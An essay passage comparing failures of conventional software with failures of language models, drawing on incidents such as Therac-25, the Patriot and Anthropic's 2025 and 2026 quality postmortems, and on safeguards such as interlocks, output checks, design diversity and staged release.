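Engineers can study a failure if they can repeat it. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed the failure records of a computer designed to keep running when parts of it broke. He pointed out that faults in software already in use are often transient, meaning the program fails once and then does the same job correctly. His remedy included running processes in pairs, so that a backup can take over and repeat the unfinished work.

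Engineers call a repeatable fault, which recurs under the same conditions, a Bohrbug, after Niels Bohr's orderly model of the atom. They call an elusive fault, which seems to come and go, a Mandelbug, after the chaotic Mandelbrot set. Gray's pairs work well against elusive faults, because two tasks that collide in one process will probably not collide again in the backup a moment later. They do not help with a repeatable fault such as the overflow on Ariane 5.

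A repeatable fault can still be rare, like the one that stopped NATS's software every time it received the same flight plan.

Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults that engineers had found in the on-board software of 18 JPL/NASA missions. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) gives the shares, from which the numbers below follow:

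| Type of fault | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | 61.4% | 319 |
| Elusive, not related to ageing | 32.1% | 167 |
| Elusive and ageing-related | 4.4% | 23 |
| Not clearly classified | 2.1% | 11 |
| Total | 100% | 520 |

An ageing-related fault can make failures more likely the longer a system runs, as one did in the Patriot. More than a third of the faults in this spacecraft software were elusive. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study*, estimated a similar share, roughly 20% to 40%, for one software product already in use. The share seemed to fall as the product aged.

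These figures partly reflect how much the engineers knew. The Therac-25 fault at Tyler was elusive for AECL's engineers, but Fritz Hager could repeat it once he had learned how fast to type. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that elusive faults tend to need more factors to coincide, including indirect ones. An engineer who identifies all the factors can often make an elusive fault repeatable.

Trying again also seems to help less in serious accidents than Gray's analysis might suggest. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about nine in ten of them in aerospace. She judged rebooting ineffective against wrong output, and unreliable even when the software had simply stopped. The Patriot was one of the exceptions. Her finding and Gray's may both be right, because a fault that goes away after a restart is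 less likely to end in a famous accident.

### The same question, a different answer

A language model may give different answers to the same question even when developers set it to always pick the most probable token (a word or part of a word) rather than choose at random.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers switched off random choice in a large Qwen model and asked it 1,000 times to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference between answers does not necessarily mean that one is wrong.

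Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

To save time, a server handles requests from several users together as a batch. The size of the batch affects how the server divides up the additions, so the number of people using the service can slightly change the results. This usually doesn't change the answer. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different token.

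The server would produce exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user can see or control the other users' requests. A more common explanation for varying answers is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, which would resemble a race condition. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation because the calculations a language model needs for an answer don't depend on which processor finishes first.

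The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the additions for each request ran in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations increased the time a server took to process a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42, or about 60%, though the code could still be improved.

Code and models therefore differ in reproducibility by degree, and in this test the size of the difference depended mainly on computing time. A model's errors can even be easier to repeat than a programming fault. In the object-detection tests described earlier, models missed mostly the same objects in every run, whereas GE's engineers struggled to trigger the XA/21's race condition at all. Repeating a model's error is less useful, though, because it seldom leads to a line of code that an engineer can correct.

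### Crashes and plausible wrong answers

Gray also wanted software to make its failures obvious. *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) quotes his rule that a module should either work correctly or "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating". In an interview with ACM Queue, the database engineer Bruce Lindsay gave similar advice for systems that store data permanently: "don't blunder forward if you're not sure what you're doing". A program can follow this advice only if it contains a check that detects the problem, and the Mars Climate Orbiter software had no check for units.

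Conventional failures are often hard to notice because the software produces wrong output instead of stopping, as it did in 85% of Prokop's 55 incidents. A stopped computer is easier to detect, since a separate timer can raise an alarm when the computer no longer responds. The classification involves some judgement. Prokop counts Ariane 5 as a case of wrong output although its guidance computers shut down, presumably because the launcher then steered by their diagnostic data.

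Her sample probably exaggerates the share of wrong output, because people are more likely to deal with a crash before it does serious harm. But the pattern also appears in everyday programming. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) surveyed programmers about bugs they had dealt with, mostly in commercial software. Most of the bugs showed up as incorrect behaviour, while 17 showed up as crashes, five as hangs and three as corrupted data. Customers discovered a quarter of the bugs.

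A language model's wrong answer doesn't normally cause an exception, because the program that produced it ran as it should. Even if model errors never caused exceptions, that 100% would be only 15 percentage points above Prokop's 85%. The comparison is rough, because it sets accidents against ordinary answers, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that conventional software usually makes its failures obvious.

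Unlike most conventional programs, models also assign a probability to each token, and users can ask them how sure they are. If the model is calibrated, people can use these figures to decide which answers to check. Suppose it gives 900 answers with 99% confidence and 100 with 60%. It will make about 9 errors in the first group and 40 in the second, so a person who checks only the 100 doubtful answers will find about 40 of the 49 errors. If it gave all 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, it could be just as well calibrated, but its confidence figures wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

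Training can weaken the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 2023, the probabilities it gave its answers matched its accuracy closely after the first stage of training, but much less closely after later stages. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result can't show how well current models recognise their own errors.

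### Minutes to notice an outage, weeks to notice bad answers

Anthropic's records for its Claude models allow a more direct comparison, because the same service sometimes returned errors and sometimes returned worse answers. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an outage on 16 June in which about 10% of requests to the affected models failed. The outage began at 17:23 UTC and ended within two hours, and the company posted a notice six minutes after it began. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a similar outage in September, which lasted 80 minutes. The company posted a notice seven minutes after that one began.

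In August 2025, by contrast, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults:

- **Misdirected requests.** From 5 August, a routing program sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to the way the system spread its load then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
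- **A wrong setting.** From 25 August, some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some of the code that Claude wrote contained syntax errors.
- **A compiler fault.** A change to the code that selects tokens triggered an old fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The software sometimes discarded the most probable token.

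These were all conventional faults in the software that runs the models, not in the trained parameters, and engineers could find and correct them. To a user, though, the model seemed to have become less capable.

Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the routing fault began. That delay was roughly 6,000 times as long as the one before the notice of the June 2026 outage. The comparison is crude because the routing fault affected few requests at first. But the faults behind the bad answers were all conventional software faults, so the delay depended less on whether a fault was in code or in a model than on whether it produced an error message.

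A model's normal errors can also help hide a new fault. Suppose a model normally gives 500 bad answers per 10,000 requests, and a routing fault then spoils 40 answers that would have been good. Bad answers rise from 500 to 540, which is easy to mistake for chance. If the service had never given a bad answer before, the same 40 would be obvious.

According to Anthropic, its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to users' conversations, and the faults produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), credits users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

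The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who criticised Anthropic on the forum Hacker News for an apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and for planning to rely more on evaluations of the model's answers. His criticism seems fair, since a test of the token-selection code can require an exact result even when nobody can define a perfect answer to a user's question.

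Confidence scores would probably not have exposed the stray Thai characters. The wrong setting had raised the probabilities of those tokens, so a score calculated from those probabilities would also have been high.

### Repairs that cause new failures

The best repairs change only what was wrong, as AECL's correction of the Yakima fault did. But many repairs have unintended effects. In Adams's data on IBM's products, earlier corrections caused most of the failures.

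In December 2024 engineers at Anthropic added a workaround for a problem that occasionally made the software drop a token. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had corrected the cause, and exposed the compiler fault that the workaround had also been masking. The Therac-20's protective circuits had masked a software fault in much the same way. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate calculation behind the problem with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

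Developers usually can't repair a large model's error by changing one number, so they retrain the model or change its prompt, the written instructions it receives. Retraining alters many parameters at once, and a new instruction can affect answers unrelated to the original problem. The damage may not show in an overall score. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and an updated version answers 930. The update may have corrected 30 answers and spoiled none, or it may have corrected 80 and spoiled 50, which would make the new version worse for customers who relied on those 50.

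To count the spoiled answers properly, developers also need to run the old version twice. If 20 of its correct answers become wrong on the second run, about 20 of the 50 may have nothing to do with the new version.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt instruction that the company added in April 2026 to make its programming tool less wordy. The instruction limited text between steps to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless a task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. The 3% is a net figure, so the share of answers that became worse may have been larger.

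An ordinary programming mistake in the same tool lasted longer. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. A bug caused the program to delete it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and engineers fixed it after 15 days. When they later gave the faulty change and the relevant code to both models, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

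Undoing an update is about equally easy for code and for models. Engineers can restore an old prompt or set of parameters as exactly as an old program, if the surrounding systems still work with the old version, which they did not at Knight Capital. Removing a single error while keeping the new version is harder with a model. In conventional code, engineers can often work out which functions use the changed lines and concentrate their tests there, but in a large model almost any answer might change, so they have to test much more broadly and may still miss answers that became worse.

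That is a difference in degree, but its size is uncertain. Adams traced failures to earlier corrections, while Anthropic measured a fall in a test score, and there is no way to convert one figure into the other. A fair comparison would give code and models the same task and count how many previously correct results become wrong after each repair.

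## What operators can foresee, and which safeguards work against unknown faults

Engineers can repair a fault only after someone has found it. Until then, operators can try to learn from experience when to distrust the system, or rely on safeguards that limit the harm whatever the fault is.

### Learning where a system fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to test how well people learn when an AI is wrong. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line, and a simulated AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead press a button that found the right answer but paid nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only for kinds of object that Marvin got right more than 80% of the time (4 × 0.8 = 16 × 0.2). Players couldn't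 judge the objects themselves, so they could score well only by working out which kinds Marvin got wrong.

For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about the 45th object. Players did worse when the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, or when the objects had more visible features.

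Random exceptions could make the rule almost impossible to learn. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never about the others, the share of players who chose correctly rose towards 100% with practice. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share stayed near 50%, though anyone who knew the rule could have been right at least 85% of the time. Each version of the game had only 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter as spam, so people may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

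Consistent errors also help when people have to react quickly. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from incoming missiles in a video game. Software aimed at the missiles, while the player fired and could take over the aiming at any time. One version of the software made aiming errors that were always in the same direction, such as too high and to the right, while another erred in random directions. The researchers adjusted both to hit about 70% of the missiles on their own, and made a poorer pair that hit about 30%.

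| Help with aiming | Missiles hit | Trust (1 to 11) | Seconds of manual aiming per 90-second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, consistent errors | 82% | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| Good, random errors | 72% | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Poor, consistent errors | 60% | 2.2 | 24.2 |
| Poor, random errors | 58% | 2.2 | 27.7 |
| None | 64% | | 25.1 |

Players raised the good software's hit rate by about 12 percentage points when its errors were consistent, but by only about 2 when they were random. With the poor software, consistency made little difference, and players hit fewer missiles than they did without help.

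People who know which conditions make a system fail can sometimes keep it out of them. In a study reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), researchers planted failures in an AI for a strategy game. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this used their own units to draw the enemies elsewhere.

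### Errors that people overlook or accept

A consistent pattern in a system's errors is harder to notice when the errors are rare. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026), 24 people watched a simulated model identify the letters S and H. In some rounds it was better at one letter than the other. When it was right 60% of the time overall, people trusted it less on the worse letter. When it was right 90% of the time, they trusted it about equally on both, although it made 12 errors on one letter and 4 on the other. Telling half of the participants in advance which letter the model handled better made no difference to their ratings. The participants only watched, so people who had something to lose might have learned more.

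People also follow advice they could easily recognise as wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants judged whether images of invented tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave some of them systematically wrong advice. In the third experiment, a general warning that AI makes mistakes gave some protection, but people who had the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked alone. The consistency of an AI's errors therefore doesn't protect people who don't check its advice.

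According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. Errors on easy tasks might therefore damage trust more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, in which 577 people watched an AI draw ten diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it to win 50 cents. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Whether the errors were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that users may accept strange errors if the pattern is clear.

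It is less certain that a large language model's errors form a pattern people can learn. The essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* describes them as seemingly random in timing and not clustered around topics. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) did find clusters when they sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a user who memorised it would still be unprepared for nearly nine errors in ten. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns.

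The same researchers taught 20 people descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses on exam questions. Afterwards, 18 were better at predicting when it would fail. But they got worse on some subjects, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The study had no comparison group and showed people the same questions twice, so some of the overall improvement may have come from practice. An earlier study found that such teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may know the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

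*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that research comparing different patterns of AI error is still scarce. Much of it uses games with small stakes, but the experiments consistently show that people need to see both the feature that separates good cases from bad ones and enough errors to learn from.

### Why experience did not warn the operators

The people in the accidents usually had neither. In each of these cases, what they could see looked ordinary, and the outcome depended on something else:

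| Failure | What people could see | What made it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 at Tyler | A corrected letter | The speed of the correction |
| Patriot at Dhahran | A battery in normal operation | Hours since start-up |
| Knight Capital | Ordinary customer orders | A flag that started old code on one server |
| NATS | A valid flight plan | Six conditions, including a duplicate name |

Some of these rules could be stated in a sentence, but people can't apply even a simple rule without the information it depends on. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, in which cases that differ for the machine look the same to the person. For example, a player of their game might see an object's size but not its shape. If Marvin fails only on small circles, and half of the small objects are circles, its failures on small objects will seem random, and the player's best option is to distrust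 Marvin on all of them. AECL's first precaution after the Tyler accidents, disabling the cursor-up key, was equally crude because it prevented harmless slow corrections as well as dangerous fast ones.

The Patriot crew wouldn't have learned from experience that running time mattered, because the battery gave no sign that its radar was searching in the wrong place. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first overdose, while Bansal's players saw dozens of errors that cost 16 cents each. Users of reliable systems see few failures to learn from, and learning from failures is unacceptable when each one may kill someone.

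A designer may therefore be able to predict a failure that a user cannot. Someone with the code could have calculated the Patriot's limit before the war, but the crew needed to be told how many hours the system could run before a restart. The Army's warning about "very long run times" resembled the general warning in Vicente and Matute's experiment, which gave only limited protection. The FAA's order to restart the 787 every 120 days worked better because airlines could measure the running time and knew when to act.

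Users of a language model, by contrast, can see the whole question and meet plenty of errors, but the boundary between success and failure is irregular. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its reliability changes from one prompt to a similar one.

### Interlocks

An interlock is a separate device that blocks a dangerous action or forces a safe one. The family with the faulty thermostat could attach a frost switch to the upstairs pipe and wire it directly to the boiler, so the boiler runs whenever the pipe is below 5 °C. This would have prevented the freeze on the night the door stood open, and also when a fire warmed the hall, even though the thermostat's code was then following its specification. The person who fits the switch doesn't need to know about either problem.

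The switch works because it can measure the danger, has its own sensor, and can act regardless of what the program does. Knight Capital's $2 million limit on its account did not meet the last condition, because exceeding it did not stop any orders. AECL gave up much of this protection when it removed hardware interlocks from the Therac-25. An interlock can also hide a fault, as the Therac-20's blown fuses show, so someone should investigate each time it operates.

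This holds however engineers made the program, so the frost switch would protect the pipe just as well from a learned thermostat. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train whose doors have pressure sensors to keep them from trapping a passenger the camera system has missed. Similarly, a company can let a language model make refunds but have its payment system reject any above $500. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, distinguish a check that can block an action from a prompt instruction to be careful. They are describing their own company's product, but the distinction applies to any system, because a model may fail to follow a prompt. An interlock is much less useful when the harm comes from the words themselves, such as false medical advice, because no sensor measures whether a sentence is true.

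### A simple controller in reserve

An interlock usually blocks or forces a single action. Some systems have to keep operating after the main program goes wrong, so they need another program to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves its safe limits.

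The module has to switch while the simple controller can still succeed. For example, a driverless train approaching the end of its track at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 1) = 200 metres to stop. But if the module checks only every half second, a faulty controller might speed the train up between checks. If the train gained speed at 1 metre per second every second, it would cover about 10 metres before the next check and reach 20.5 metres per second, from which it needs 210 metres to stop. So the module must brake as soon as less than about 220 metres of track remain.

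The calculation assumes that the complex controller behaves as badly as possible, so it holds for a learned controller as well as a hand-written one. But it requires correct measurements of speed and position, brakes that perform as expected, and a safe state within reach. A train can stop and wait, but a launcher needs a fallback that can keep steering using its own source of attitude data.

The method is less reliable when the module depends on a learned model. Engineers know where the track ends, but the module must rely on a detector to find a person on it. A second detector that looks for unfamiliar objects will miss some too. The National Academies committee explains that a learned system may represent only the features its training task required, so a new kind of object that differs in some other way can look familiar. The committee recommends that a car slow down when it can't identify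 something ahead, which gives it more time to do so, but this helps only if the system registers its uncertainty.

### Checks on the output

A plausibility check tests whether a result could be right without working out the exact answer. The check that NATS's supplier dropped in 2021 was based on the fact that a flight can't leave UK airspace before entering it. Telstra's machines could have rejected a clock that jumped back almost 20 years. To be useful, a check must test a condition that wrong results violate. A simple range check, for example, might not have caught the Mars Climate Orbiter's impulse figures.

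The system also needs a safe response when a result fails the check. The thermostat's rule for discarding readings was a plausibility check, but the house froze because the program kept using the old reading indefinitely. A better version might accept the new temperature after three similar readings, or sound an alarm.

Such checks work for some outputs of learned models. A program can confirm that a proposed timetable never puts two trains on one platform at once, whether a person or a model wrote it. But many free-text answers have no such property to test; a false birthday, for example, looks just like a true one. *Planning for Mistakes* notes that if people could easily detect a wrong prediction directly, they might not need the model. Designers therefore often rely on indirect signs, such as a train leaning too far in a curve or a customer's complaint, and these may come too late.

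A second model can check the first, with limited success. If the first model gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000 and the checker catches 80% of them, 10 get through. If the checker fails on many of the same inputs as the first model and catches only half, 25 get through. In either case, a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers would also send about 48 of them back for review.

### Design diversity

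Engineers can also build two systems differently in the hope that they won't fail together. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear power, where the main concern about common-cause failure is that identical copies share systematic faults, and diversity is the established defence. But programming the systems separately is, by itself, a weak form of diversity, as Knight and Leveson's experiment and flight 72 showed.

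It is usually more valuable for the systems to measure different things. A camera and a pressure sensor in a train door may both fail, but poor light will affect only the camera. Two vision models don't have this advantage, and models from different companies often choose the same wrong point in an image. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests that models trained for different tasks are less likely to fail together.

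Diversity also requires a way to settle disagreements. With three numerical readings, a system can take the middle value. Written answers have no middle value, and they can all be correct even when their wording differs. Nor does agreement between them show that they are true. A person can at least treat disagreement between models as a reason to check.

### Staged release

Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm from a new fault, provided the fault appears during the trial. Suppose a fault affects one request in a million on a service that handles 10 million a day. A full release would cause about ten failures a day. If only 1% of requests go to the new version, it handles 100,000 a day and has about a 10% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. By the 3/n rule for clean records, a 95% chance of seeing the fault takes 3 million requests, or 30 days.

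Even a 30-day trial will not expose a fault if nothing in the trial triggers it. Google's regional release did not expose its fault because the trigger was a later change to policy data. Engineers therefore need to stage changes to data as well as code.

Staged release suits learned models too, but somebody has to recognise the failures, and a slightly higher share of wrong answers is harder to spot than a crash. Anthropic's systems misdirected requests for weeks before the company opened a public incident. Rollback, which means returning to the old version, also can't reverse what the new one has already done. *Planning for Mistakes* therefore recommends making actions reversible where possible, for example by offering free returns when a model chooses clothes for customers. Knight Capital had no such option for its unwanted trades.

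An update can also make users' knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reports that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse if it fails on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. The paper recommends training new versions to avoid such errors. Otherwise, a player who has learned to distrust small circles may have to start learning again with a new Marvin that fails on large squares, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.
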